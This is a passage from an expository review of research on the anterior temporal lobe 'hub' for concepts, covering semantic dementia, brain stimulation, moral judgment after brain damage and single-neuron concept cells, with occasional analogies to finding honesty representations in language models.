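Semantic dementia damages more than the proposed hub. Rouse and colleagues note that, as the disease spreads, atrophy also occurs further back in the temporal lobes and in prefrontal areas. *The neuropsychological profiles and semantic-critical regions of right semantic dementia* found slight atrophy in the orbital frontal lobes, above the eyes, even in mildly affected patients. Some of the lost knowledge might therefore have depended on these other areas.

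Hoffman, Jones and Lambon Ralph (2012), in *The degraded concept representation system in semantic dementia*, used 43 sets of picture-naming results to try to separate the effects of damage to the hub from those of damage to the visual spoke. Familiar and typical things were easier to name at every stage of the disease, as we would expect from damage to a hub. Things that people know largely by colour and shape became harder to name only in the later stages. Hoffman and colleagues attribute this to atrophy that spreads backwards into the visual spoke. Their explanation fits the order in which the difficulties appeared, but it relies on correlations between kinds of object and stages of disease.

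Temporarily disrupting a healthy brain, as in the magnetic-pulse experiment on naming animals and tools, avoids the problem of spreading atrophy. But magnetic pulses cannot directly reach the underside of the lobe, where the theory places the centre of the hub.

Shimotake, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014) tested it in six patients in Japan in *Direct Exploration of the Role of the Ventral Anterior Temporal Lobe*. Surgeons had placed electrodes on the surface of the patients' brains to plan operations for epilepsy or, in one case, a tumour. While the patients named pictures, electrodes at and around the same small area on the underside of the lobe recorded strong responses, mostly between about a quarter and half a second after each picture appeared. The researchers then passed current through the electrodes to disrupt the area, but had to stop early in two patients because of pain or other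 symptoms.

The current interfered with naming, following spoken commands and reading kanji, the Japanese characters whose pronunciation depends partly on knowing the word. It rarely interfered with reading kana, which spell out sounds. One of the two patients who took a milder version of the test called a raccoon a "koala" and a sheep a "deer", the kind of error that patients with semantic dementia make.

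Two other patients had to choose the word closest in meaning to another word, and the number closest in value to another number. With the current on, one patient's accuracy on words fell from 100 to 65 per cent, with no change on numbers. The other patient's accuracy on words fell from 100 to 48 per cent, while responses to numbers were only slightly slower and less accurate. The current slowed judgements about abstract words as well as concrete ones. This matters because value concepts such as honesty are abstract, and a hub that handled only concrete concepts would be a poor model for them.

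The current might also have affected other areas. Stimulating this part of the brain produces a response in Wernicke's area, a region further back that is important for understanding speech. Shimotake and colleagues think this spread is unlikely to explain their results, partly because current is strongest directly beneath the electrode, but they could not rule it out. They suggest placing electrodes over the connected part of Wernicke's area to test whether stimulation there causes the same selective problem.

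### Why damage to one side does less harm

Surgeons sometimes remove the front of one temporal lobe to treat epilepsy. Most patients lose little of what they know, though a large loss might be expected if that region contains the hub. *Taking both sides* examined 20 people with damage to one temporal lobe and found that only one had even a mild comprehension problem.

The amount of missing tissue does not explain the difference. Rouse and colleagues compared their 16 patients with 17 people who had undergone surgery on one side of the brain. The right-sided operations had removed about as much anterior temporal lobe tissue as the disease had destroyed across both sides, and the left-sided operations had removed less. The table gives average scores.

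| Test | Healthy | Left side removed | Right side removed | Semantic dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming pictures (out of 30) | 29.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 8.2 |
| Matching related pictures (out of 32) | 30.5 | 28.6 | 29.0 | 16.3 |
| Choosing synonyms (out of 48) | 47.9 | 42.8 | 44.9 | 36.6 |
| Matching words to pictures (out of 36) | 35.9 | 35.8 | 36.0 | 32.0 |

One-sided surgery still impairs semantic knowledge. On a combined measure, 71 per cent of the surgical patients scored below the normal range. Most also had trouble matching famous faces and landmarks to their names, which requires very specific knowledge. *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, by Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues, reviews earlier work in which surgical patients took two to three times as long as older healthy people even on simple tests.

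Schapiro and colleagues explained the pattern by splitting the hub of the original simulation into left and right halves. Each half had dense connections within itself and to the spokes, but only a tenth of the possible connections to the other half. They then removed the same total number of connections from either one half or both. Networks damaged in both halves did much worse.

This happens because damage both distorts and weakens a half's patterns. If only one half is damaged, its distorted signal is weak, so the intact half dominates. If both are equally damaged, neither can correct the other.

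For a simplified network, their equations reduce to a short formula. Let L and R be the fractions of incoming connections that survive on the left and right, and suppose that an object's name and its picture originally produced identical patterns in the hub. After damage, the average similarity between those patterns is

similarity = (L² + R²) / (L + R)

The squares appear because damage to a side reduces both how well its patterns match and how much they count towards the overall similarity. If each side loses half its connections, the similarity falls to 0.5. If one side loses all its connections and the other loses none, it stays at 1. If one side loses half and the other none, it is 0.83, so by this measure a half-damaged side is worse than a missing one. In the full simulation, however, losing a whole side reduced accuracy slightly.

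Recovery may also help the surgical patients, who had their operations more than ten years earlier on average. *Using a combination of fMRI and anterior temporal lobe rTMS*, a study that combined magnetic stimulation with brain scans, suggests that the right side can keep contributing when the left is disrupted. But Schapiro and colleagues found that one-sided damage did less harm than two-sided damage even in networks that were not retrained, so recovery is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

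A language model that represented honesty in two places could behave the same way. Ablating one might change little, while adding noise to both could do far more harm, even if the total damage were the same.

### One store or two?

The left and right anterior temporal lobes might also hold different kinds of knowledge. Gainotti (2014), in *Why Are the Right and Left Hemisphere Conceptual Representations Different?*, argues that the left holds mainly verbal knowledge and the right mainly knowledge from pictures and other sensory experience. When the disease has damaged both, the patient fails every kind of test and seems to have lost a single amodal store. Gainotti thinks the early stages show how the knowledge is really organized, because atrophy at that point is often much worse on one side.

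*Famous People Knowledge and the Right and Left Temporal Lobes* (Snowden, Thompson and Neary, 2011) provides some of the best evidence for this view. Patients with more atrophy on the right had relatively more difficulty with famous faces and visual tasks, while those with more on the left had relatively more difficulty with names and verbal tasks. Two patients showed clearly opposite patterns. Snowden and colleagues consider these results a challenge to the idea of an amodal hub.

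Other comparisons find smaller differences between left and right damage. Rice, Caswell and colleagues (2018), in *The Roles of Left Versus Right Anterior Temporal Lobes in Semantic Memory*, tested 40 people after surgery on the left or right temporal lobe. Both groups had trouble with words, objects and famous faces, and they differed only in degree. Rouse and colleagues found no reliable difference between left and right surgery in matching faces or landmarks to names, but with only ten and seven patients they could easily have missed a modest one. *The neuropsychological profiles and semantic-critical regions of right semantic dementia* compared mildly ill patients and found similar semantic deficits whichever side had more atrophy, although patients with more atrophy on the left were worse at naming and reading.

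Supporters of the hub attribute these differences to its connections. The left side has stronger links to areas that produce speech, and the right side probably receives more input from areas that process faces. One store could then serve both words and pictures, with each side contributing somewhat more to one of them. Woollams, Lindley and colleagues (2017) found in *Laterality of anterior temporal lobe repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation* that how much magnetic pulses disrupt picture naming depends on which side receives them, as this explanation would predict.

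The graded hub fits most of the evidence, but it is hard to refute because it is compatible with almost any moderate difference between the left and right sides of the brain. The accounts differ more clearly about extreme cases. Damage to the left side alone should cause at least mild trouble with pictures too if there is one graded store, but could leave knowledge of pictures almost intact if there are two stores.

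Magnetic stimulation experiments have so far given conflicting results. In one, which Gainotti acknowledges as an exception to his pattern, pulses to either temporal pole disrupted the understanding of words and pictures equally. *Unifying Divergent Conceptions in Nonfluent/Agrammatic and Semantic Primary Progressive Aphasia* (Teichmann and Nakamura, 2026) describes a later result from priming tasks, which measure how one word or picture affects responses to the next without asking people to think about meaning. In these tasks, verbal meaning depended only on the left side, while the meaning of visible objects depended on the right side, with verbal feedback from the left.

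Teichmann and Nakamura propose a compromise in which semantic dementia covers a continuum of verbal, visual and social problems that overlap more as the disease spreads. Silveri judges the hub-and-spoke model the most robust of the theories in which information converges to form abstract concepts, but notes that some researchers place the convergence in the parietal lobes instead. By 2026, then, the case for a strictly uniform hub was weak, but researchers had not settled whether there is one graded store or two closely linked ones.

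The disagreement about format is partly about terms. Gainotti objects to a store of abstract, language-like propositions. The hub in the simulations contains learned patterns of activity, not propositions, and Lambon Ralph now prefers "transmodal" to "amodal". The number of stores matters more in practice for AI, because Prediction 2, that an intervention found in text will also work on pictures, assumes a single store.

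### Necessary for knowledge, or the place that holds it?

Together, the patient studies and stimulation experiments provide strong evidence that people need the anterior temporal lobes to use concepts normally, which counts against distributed-only theories. But a region can be necessary for using knowledge without storing that knowledge.

A patient who draws a duck with four legs may still have a record of ducks' legs in visual areas but no working route to it. Failing consistently, even with hints, is good evidence against a temporary retrieval problem, but a permanently broken route would cause the same failures. The stimulation results don't settle whether the disease destroys the record or only the route to it. Shimotake and colleagues' patients lost access to word meanings only briefly, so the current interrupted their use of the knowledge without destroying it.

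Patients gave the duck the legs of more familiar animals, and called the elephant a horse before they called it an animal. These errors are easiest to explain if the damaged region represents similar things in similar ways. Bare pointers to each concept would not do that, but the compressed summaries in Binder's version of convergence zones might. The errors don't show how much of the detail about each concept the region holds.

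Silveri sees degenerative disease as more useful than stroke for studying brain function because it follows networks of connected areas, whereas stroke damage follows blood vessels and cuts across functional boundaries. But because the connected areas decline together, it is difficult to assign a loss to one point in a network.

Ablation in a language model raises the same problem. If a model can no longer define honesty after researchers switch off a layer, that layer may have stored the knowledge, or it may only have passed on information from earlier layers. But researchers can restore the layer exactly, look for the information in the activity of earlier layers, and repeat the experiment on a different layer, none of which is possible with a patient.

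## What happens to values when concepts are lost

Prediction 4 was that a value concept, its valence and the disposition to act on it can be separated. Semantic dementia is a partial test of this in people, because it erodes concepts while sparing much else. If valence is a spoke, patients who have lost the details of a word's meaning should still sense whether the word stands for something good or bad.

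### Good and bad without the details

*Valence as principal dimension of the semantic space in primary progressive aphasia* (Liuzzi, Meersmans and colleagues, 2025) compared ten patients with early primary progressive aphasia with 79 healthy volunteers, two of whom did not finish. The researchers chose 32 Dutch words, each clearly abstract or concrete and either positive or negative, and matched the groups of words on other properties, such as how common they were. In each of 192 trials, participants saw three words at the corners of a triangle and picked the two closest in meaning.

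The instructions for this task did not mention valence or concreteness, so the choices show which properties people use when not told what to look for. Participants had already done a separate task about concreteness, which should, if anything, have made them more likely to use concreteness in this one.

The researchers then built a map of the words from these choices. They assumed that

chance of pairing A with B ∝ exp(−distance from A to B)

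so words that people often paired ended up close together. Finally, they checked which published ratings of the words predicted their positions on the map. The table lists the ratings that did so reliably, with their regression coefficients. Dominance is how far a word suggests being in control, and arousal is how stirring it is.

| Group | First axis of the map | Second axis of the map |
|---|---|---|
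| Healthy volunteers | concreteness (0.39), valence (0.34) | dominance (2.09), arousal (−1.45) |
| Patients | valence (−0.72) | valence (0.46) |

The signs are arbitrary, since flipping a map doesn't change the distances on it. The important difference is that concreteness no longer predicted position on either axis of the patients' map, while valence predicted it on both. The patients' words also formed looser clusters and spread into a ring, a pattern this method tends to produce when the words' positions are uncertain.

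When Liuzzi and colleagues analysed the ten patients individually, valence was a reliable predictor in eight and concreteness in only one. One unusual patient had near-normal picture naming and complained mainly about memory, but excluding this person hardly changed the results.

In two further tasks, participants saw pairs of words and chose the more positive word in one task and the more concrete word in the other. For valence, the patients' average correlation with published ratings was 0.53, against 0.55 for the volunteers. For concreteness, it was 0.45 against 0.55. That difference could be due to chance, although three patients, who were also the worst at naming pictures, did clearly worse than the volunteers. Most patients could therefore still judge concreteness when asked, even though they had stopped using it to decide which words belonged together.

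A study of ten patients can easily miss an effect, so the finding that valence still mattered is more secure than the finding that concreteness did not. Liuzzi and colleagues tested each patient only once, so they cannot say whether the effect of valence persists as the disease advances, and they had too few patients to compare left-sided with right-sided damage.

The result fits Prediction 4 but is hard to explain with the original simulation. In the 2004 network, words connected to other spokes only through the hub, so damaging the hub should have made it harder to get from a word to its valence. A damaged hub might still separate good from bad, as the damaged network still separated living things from man-made ones, but the patients' choices no longer followed the distinction between abstract and concrete, which is about as broad.

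Liuzzi and colleagues suspect that valence does not depend on the hub. They suggest that the anterior temporal lobe binds the concrete, sensory features of a word's meaning, and that other regions link the word to its valence. In support, they cite recordings in which the brain responds to a written word's valence after about 200 milliseconds, earlier than it usually responds to meaning. They also cite a study of eight patients whose ability to recognize a word's valence was associated with their ability to recognize it as a word, rather than with their knowledge of what it relates to. Similarly, in other earlier work, patients could tell whether a facial expression was pleasant or unpleasant but could not identify the particular emotion. If Liuzzi and colleagues are right, the hub combines less than Lambon Ralph and colleagues propose.

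### Social concepts and the consequences of behaviour

Valence alone is a poor guide to conduct. A person who knows that "stingy" and "tactless" are both negative but cannot tell them apart will not know what to do differently. In *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour*, Zahn, Green and colleagues (2017) asked whether knowing what such words mean is separate from knowing what behaviour leads to. They tested 19 healthy people and 19 patients with degeneration of the frontal and temporal lobes. Some patients had semantic dementia. Others had behavioural frontotemporal dementia, a related disease that starts with changes in personality and conduct, and several had features of both.

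In the test of social concepts, participants saw a word such as "adventurous" and decided whether "courage" or "controlled" was more closely related to it. In the test of consequences, they read about an action and chose its more likely result. In one item about long-term consequences, they chose whether ignoring an employer's requests would lead to a fall in one's standard of living or a violent attack. Other items were about short-term consequences, such as whether an employee would respond to punishment with verbal or physical violence.

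The patients averaged 66 per cent on social concepts, compared with 90 per cent for the healthy group. They averaged 75 per cent on long-term consequences, compared with 87, and 90 per cent on short-term ones, compared with 97. They did as well as healthy people on a visual task with the same format, so the format does not explain their lower scores.

Opposite patterns can cancel out in an average, so Zahn and colleagues also looked for individual patients whose scores on two tests differed by more than chance would explain. Six did worse on social concepts than on long-term consequences, and one showed the reverse. Five did worse on long-term than on short-term consequences, and one showed the reverse. In one of those five, the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how likely each correct answer seemed.

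They then compared the scores with brain scans from 15 of the patients. For each patient, they subtracted the score on social concepts from the score on long-term consequences, and the volume of the upper part of the right anterior temporal lobe from the volume of the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain. Patients with relatively more frontopolar loss did relatively worse on long-term consequences, and those with relatively more temporal loss did relatively worse on social concepts. The relationship explained 30 per cent of the variation between patients. It did not appear in two comparison regions or in the healthy group.

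The link only just reached statistical significance, and the scans did not include three of the six patients who were selectively worse on social concepts. The claim that the ability to foresee consequences can be lost while social concepts survive also relies heavily on one patient. But another analysis makes the separation more plausible, because patients' scores on general tests of meaning correlated with their scores on social concepts but not with their scores on long-term consequences. Social concepts therefore behave like part of a person's general store of meaning, while foreseeing an action's consequences seems to require something more than that store.

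Zahn and colleagues also conclude that many of these patients behave inappropriately because they no longer know what is appropriate. Doctors often describe them instead as disinhibited, as if they know but cannot restrain themselves. On Zahn and colleagues' view, patients who cannot foresee distant consequences will look impulsive even if their self-control is normal. However, the tests measured knowledge rather than conduct, so they cannot show how much of any patient's behaviour the missing knowledge explains.

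### A special area or a graded hub?

Several earlier brain-scanning studies, including one by Zahn, found that the upper part of the anterior temporal lobe responded more to social concepts than to others. Some researchers took this as evidence that the area is dedicated to social knowledge. Prediction 5 was that specialization for value concepts would be gradual, so a dedicated area would count against it.

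Conventional scanners pick up little signal from the hub's centre on the underside of the temporal lobe, so the earlier studies could have missed a strong response to social concepts there. *Mapping the Multiple Graded Contributions of the Anterior Temporal Lobe Representational Hub* (Binney, Hoffman and Lambon Ralph, 2016) repeated Zahn's experiment with a method that recovers this signal. Nineteen healthy adults matched social words, such as "cautious" with "careful", and words about what animals do or are good for. The researchers added a third set, of abstract words with no social content, such as "edition" and "version". These were about as easy to picture, as common and as variable in meaning across contexts as the social words. A number task served as the baseline.

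The centre of the hub responded to all three kinds of word, with no significant difference between them. The upper part and tip of the lobe responded more to social words, as Zahn had found, but this response was weaker than the one at the centre. The extra response to social words was also smaller when they were compared with the matched abstract words. For that comparison, a search of the whole brain found no significant difference, but a search limited to the anterior temporal lobes found one on each side.

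These results favour the graded hub. If a dedicated area handled social concepts alone, the centre of the hub should have responded little to them. Binney and colleagues attribute the extra response at the edge to its connections with regions involved in emotion. But they had deliberately kept emotional words out of the matched set, so part of the difference might come from valence instead of social meaning. Pexman, Diveica and Binney (2023), in *Social semantics*, describe later work in which parts of the left anterior temporal lobe responded somewhat differently to how social, how emotional and how abstract a word was, so social meaning probably makes some contribution of its own. Pexman and colleagues also note that researchers disagree on what makes a word social. Some studies have counted knowledge of particular people, and others abstract ideas such as truth and liberty.

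Brain scans cannot show whether the edge of the hub is necessary for social concepts. Studies of brain damage and disruption test this more directly, but their results are less clear-cut. Zahn and colleagues cite a patient with tissue loss confined to the right anterior temporal lobe who had more trouble with social concepts than with others, while a patient with loss on the left had trouble with both kinds. Similarly, in healthy people, magnetic pulses to the upper part of either lobe slowed decisions about social words, but only pulses on the left also slowed decisions about other words.

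We would expect these results from a dedicated area, but also from a single hub with different connections on each side. *Social-semantic knowledge in frontotemporal dementia and after anterior temporal lobe resection* criticizes earlier patient studies for testing very different kinds of social concept without comparing them with matched non-social concepts. In its own comparison, social concepts declined about as much as non-social ones, which gives little support to a separate store.

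The two sides of the dispute also overlap. Lambon Ralph is an author of both the 2017 patient study and the scanning study, and in the patient study he and his co-authors accept that the centre of the hub responds equally to social and other concepts. Prediction 5 is reasonably well supported within the anterior temporal lobe, but it does not cover the frontopolar cortex, which lies outside the hub and seems to matter for a different kind of social knowledge.

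### Moral judgment after frontal damage

Much of the human evidence on value dispositions comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reviews the effects of such damage.

These patients usually give ordinary answers to moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to defraud the tax system. But when the dilemma involves seriously hurting or killing someone with their own hands to save several others, they approve of the harm more often than healthy people do, decide faster, and show weaker changes in skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal. Psychologists call approving the harm the utilitarian choice because it saves the most people. The patients also judge actions mainly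 by their results rather than the intentions behind them, so a failed attempt to hurt someone may seem less serious to them than to others.

They seem to know the rules, however. In one experiment, patients told strangers inappropriately personal things without embarrassment. When they later watched a recording of themselves, they recognized the lapse and were embarrassed. Zahn and colleagues discuss a similar case, a man known as EVR, whose social behaviour deteriorated after surgeons removed a tumour from the lower part of his frontal lobes. He could still describe the likely consequences of social behaviour. Zahn and colleagues suspect that the test he took relied on short-term consequences and overlearned associations, so he might have failed theirs. Even so, both examples point to a gap between knowing a norm and following it.

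In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses the split, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that patients with ventromedial damage were more likely than others to refuse unfair offers, which left them worse off. This result does not fit the common explanation that frontal damage blunts the feelings that normally stop people from doing harm, since blunted emotion should have made the patients more willing to take the money. The game also involved real gains and losses, whereas people answering the dilemmas only said what someone ought to do. Answers to dilemmas are therefore indirect evidence about dispositions, for both patients and language models.

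Damage elsewhere can shift moral judgment in the opposite direction. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016), McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues tested patients who had lost tissue in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobes that people need for vivid memories. The patients rejected utilitarian options more often than healthy people did, and said they had relied on emotional instinct. The 2018 review suggests that healthy people temper their first reaction by picturing the good an action would do, and these patients have difficulty imagining scenes. A change in moral choices after damage is therefore not enough to locate the relevant disposition in the brain, because the person may only have lost one of the inputs to the decision.

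### Morals and preferences in frontotemporal disease

Behavioural frontotemporal dementia often affects these frontal regions. In *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues (2026) found 17 studies of moral decisions in degenerative brain disease, 12 of which included patients with this form of dementia. They conclude that these patients lean towards utilitarian choices, show less emotional conflict and have trouble combining intentions with outcomes. In two of the studies, they judged attempted harm more leniently and accidental harm more harshly than healthy people did. People with Alzheimer's disease, by contrast, usually kept their aversion to directly harming others even as their reasoning declined.

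The individual studies agree less than this summary suggests. In one, 26 patients made much the same moral choices as healthy people but felt abnormally positive afterwards, and about three-fifths said they felt "extremely good" about their decisions. Not everyone accepts that utilitarian answers come from a lack of feeling, either. Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023) examined patients' own reasons in *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*. According to Capitani and colleagues' summary, the seven patients expressed more positive than negative emotion and appealed to kindness, altruism and following rules. A patient who approves of sacrificing one person may therefore still be acting on a value.

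It is also uncertain how much patients still know about norms. One study in the review compared 26 patients with people who had Alzheimer's disease and healthy volunteers, and found that all three groups knew the moral norms. In *Impairments in knowledge of social norms* (de Boer, van den Berg and colleagues, 2024), 34 patients completed a questionnaire on what is socially acceptable. The patients scored lower than healthy people and more often applied norms too strictly. Their scores correlated with their performance on tests of planning and social understanding, so the questionnaire may not measure knowledge alone. Still, it would be wrong to say that behavioural frontotemporal dementia damages dispositions and leaves concepts untouched.

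Semantic dementia would be the more useful test of the hub theory, but none of the 17 studies reports separate results for patients with that diagnosis. The gap is surprising because changes in behaviour are common in semantic dementia too, as *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* notes. Capitani and colleagues also excluded studies that dealt only with cheating or dishonesty, so their review cannot show whether patients who have lost the concept of honesty become less honest.

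The closest evidence comes from people whose disease is worst in the right anterior temporal lobe. *Clinical recognition of frontotemporal dementia with right temporal predominance* (Ulugut, Younes and colleagues, 2025) reports a consensus among 105 specialists at 52 centres. They describe patients who lose knowledge about people, sounds, flavours, emotions and social cues, and who also change in what they care about. Some eat only spaghetti or wear only blue. Others lose interest in company and spend hours on puzzles, recycling or, less often, religion. In an earlier survey of 360 patients by the same group, 78 per cent had become rigid or preoccupied in similar ways.

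Lost knowledge could explain some of this. A patient who no longer recognizes most foods may stick to the one that still seems familiar, and a patient who drinks a bottle of soap may have mistaken it for a drink rather than lost self-restraint. Some researchers propose instead that the disease disturbs the brain's reward system, so that objects come to matter more to patients than people do. The consensus does not settle how far lost knowledge accounts for changed preferences, or whether recognizing an emotion as pleasant or unpleasant depends on such knowledge at all. Its literature search ended in February 2024, before Liuzzi and colleagues published their results. Those results suggest that a sense of good and bad can survive considerable loss of meaning, at least for words, but they do not explain why someone would come to prefer puzzles to people.

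### How much of a value the hub holds

People appear to need the hub for value concepts. The hub's centre responds to words for social conduct as strongly as to other words, and patients with temporal-lobe damage lose the meanings of such words along with others. But the hub does not hold everything a person knows about a value, since knowing the consequences of dishonesty seems to draw on frontal regions as well. Most of these tests used general social words, such as "adventurous", and none examined a single moral value in depth.

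The case for placing valence in the hub is much weaker. Patients can keep a sense of good and bad after other parts of meaning have faded, which fits either a separate spoke for valence or a route from words to valence that bypasses the hub. As for dispositions, frontal damage can change what people choose even when they still recognize the norm. Losing the hub may also change behaviour, because people can't deliberately follow a norm they no longer understand, but that wouldn't mean the hub stores the tendency to follow it.

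A stronger test of Prediction 4 would measure concept, valence and disposition for a single value, such as honesty, in the same people. None of the studies described here did this. This comparison is much easier to run on a language model, because researchers can measure all three before and after an ablation.

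## Recordings from single neurons in people and single units in models

Recordings from epilepsy patients can show what a single neuron responds to. Studies of brain damage cannot, because damage destroys millions of neurons at once. Before some epilepsy operations, doctors place electrodes deep in the patient's brain for about a week to find where the seizures start, and fine wires at the electrode tips can pick up individual neurons. Researchers have found neurons that respond to very different pictures of one particular person or place, and sometimes to the name as well. AI researchers have since looked for similar units in models.

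### The "Jennifer Aniston" neuron

For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded neurons in eight patients. In a first session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers identified which pictures had set off a response, then showed three to eight views of each of those people or things in a later session. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and patients only had to indicate whether it contained a human face.

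The researchers recorded 993 units. A unit is either one neuron or a few neurons whose signals they could not separate. They counted a response only if a unit fired at least twice and its activity rose more than five standard deviations above its usual level. By this standard, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and these responded to fewer than 3 per cent of the pictures on average.

One neuron in a patient's left hippocampus fired in response to all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It responded weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures, including those of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. Her name looks nothing like her face, so visual similarity cannot explain the neuron's response to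 it. Another unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house.

Of the 132 units, 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing, but only eight responded to both pictures of a person and that person's name. Eight of the 51 also responded to a second person or thing. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each cell stands for only one thing, because they had shown each patient a tiny sample of what a person can recognize. If each cell had only one preferred concept, they would probably not have found it in that sample.

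### How many neurons respond to one concept?

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues turned this argument into an estimate in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006). The medial temporal lobe is the inner part of the temporal lobe, and includes the hippocampus, the amygdala and nearby cortex. Let a be the fraction of all recognizable things that a neuron responds to. If the neuron responds to r of the S pictures in an experiment, and every value of a was equally likely beforehand, then

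probability of a ∝ aʳ × (1 − a)ˢ⁻ʳ

One neuron's results fit a wide range of values. The researchers therefore combined 1,425 units from 34 recording sessions, including units that had not responded to anything, and estimated that a was about 0.54 per cent. They assumed that the medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons and that an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 different objects. This gives

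neurons per concept ≈ 0.0054 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 5 million

concepts per neuron ≈ 0.0054 × (10,000 to 30,000) ≈ 50 to 150

The "Jennifer Aniston" neuron would then be one of millions that respond to her, and would also respond to dozens of things the patient did not see during the experiment.

Waydo and colleagues regard 0.54 per cent as an upper limit, because most neurons near an electrode stay silent and go uncounted, and because the researchers chose pictures familiar to the patients, which were more likely to set off a response. They also assumed that every neuron has the same value of a, but their own results cast doubt on this. For a typical session with 42 units and 88 pictures, the model predicts that about 16 units will respond. On average only about eight did, although the number of pictures that set off a response was close to the prediction. This suggests that a few neurons produced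 most of the responses.

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, found that a single value of *a* fitted a more detailed set of recordings very badly. A model with two groups of neurons fitted the hippocampus well, but other areas less well. In the hippocampus, about 7 per cent of neurons responded to 2.6 per cent of the pictures, and the other 93 per cent responded to only about 0.1 per cent. The most responsive cells are the easiest to find, so the cells that researchers describe in detail are a biased sample. Magyar and Collins add that a neuron that is quiet when people look at celebrities might be much more active when they hear music.

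Even a neuron that responded to only 0.1 per cent of the things an adult can recognize would respond to between 10 and 30 of them. Losing one neuron would therefore leave a concept almost intact and slightly affect several others. By analogy, a unit in a language model that responds strongly to passages about honesty may be one of many that do, and may also respond to things that nobody has tested.

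### Across stories and names

In rats and monkeys, neurons in the hippocampus often change their response when the animal's surroundings or task change. A human neuron that responds to a particular person might likewise respond differently depending on what that person is doing. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested this in nine patients. In most sessions, patients learned two stories about each of two people. In one story, the narrator met the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas.

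Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one person or place than to the other, and only one of the 33 responded differently to the two stories. When the researchers used the activity of all the units to guess what the patient was seeing, they identified the person 84 per cent of the time and the story 46 per cent of the time, which was no better than chance. When patients later recalled the stories aloud, none of the 22 units that the researchers could still analyse distinguished between the stories.

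This kind of stability would be useful in a model because a unit that responded to honesty the same way in a business email and a fairy tale would be easier to monitor than one whose response depended on the setting.

The cells respond less consistently to different forms of the same concept. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients who learned a picture story in the evening and recalled it the next morning. Of these units, 314 responded to exactly one picture, and only 86 of the 314 (27 per cent) also responded to the written name of what it showed. This share varied between brain regions. The researchers reserved the term "concept cell" for the units that responded to both the picture and the name.

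| Region | Units that responded to one picture | Also responded to its name | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | 93 | 40 | 43% |
| Hippocampus | 98 | 31 | 32% |
| Parahippocampal cortex | 123 | 15 | 12% |

*Concept and location neurons in the human brain* (Mackay, Reber and colleagues, 2024) cites three studies that found higher shares. In two of them, 72 and 77 per cent of selective neurons responded to different depictions of the same concept. In the third, 53 per cent passed a more demanding test. The estimated share of concept cells therefore depends heavily on the test. Also, some of the cells that seemed not to respond to names might have responded too weakly to be counted.

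Niediek and colleagues found that concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active as patients recalled the corresponding part of the story, before its picture appeared. During deep sleep, concept cells for different parts of the story became active together again, but not in the story's order. The cells had responded to their pictures and names before the patients learned the story, so learning it did not create this selectivity.

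### Outside the proposed hub

All these cells were in the hippocampus, the amygdala or nearby cortex, not in the part of the anterior temporal lobe where the theory places the centre of the hub. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, note that single-neuron recordings from the anterior temporal lobe are scarce for technical reasons. So there is little direct evidence on whether the hub contains concept cells.

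Damage to the medial temporal lobe has very different effects from damage to the anterior temporal lobe. After surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe from both sides of his brain, the patient H.M. could not form new memories, but he did about as well as healthy people on tests of meaning. Researchers later attributed his subtle problems with meaning to damage that extended into the anterior temporal lobe. People with semantic dementia show roughly the reverse pattern. H.M.'s case shows that someone can keep most of their concepts after losing much of the region where researchers find concept cells.

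Arruda and Quian Quiroga link these cells, which Quian Quiroga helped discover, to memory for events. The "Jennifer Aniston" neuron was later found to also respond to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*, but not to other cast members. Another neuron responded to the inside and outside of an aeroplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*. If patients see two unrelated pictures together, a neuron that responded to one can start responding to both within hours.

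The hub in the simulations groups things by kind, so it would place Nielsen with other people and the aeroplane with other vehicles. Arruda and Quian Quiroga propose that the hippocampus makes arbitrary links, like the one between Nielsen and aeroplanes, from personal experience, and that the neocortex, including the anterior temporal lobe, holds ordered knowledge of categories. They admit that this division is hard to apply to single cases. The Nielsen link, for example, could be general knowledge about a film or the memory of watching it.

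On their account, concept cells carry little detail and act as pointers to information stored elsewhere in the cortex. Mackay and colleagues make a similar suggestion. Pointers are closer to Damasio's convergence zones than to a hub that records which things are alike. The brain could have both pointers and a hub, so this does not count against the hub. But a unit in a language model that resembles a concept cell is not evidence that the model has a hub. These recordings are also a poor guide to values such as honesty, because they measured responses to people, places, animals and objects.

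### Meaning or appearance?

Other researchers have questioned whether some of these cells respond to meaning at all. *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes "feature neurons", which respond to faces that look alike, even when they belong to different people. According to WashU's *Researchers identify brain cells key to facial recognition*, the team showed celebrities' faces to 12 patients and recorded 2,048 neurons.

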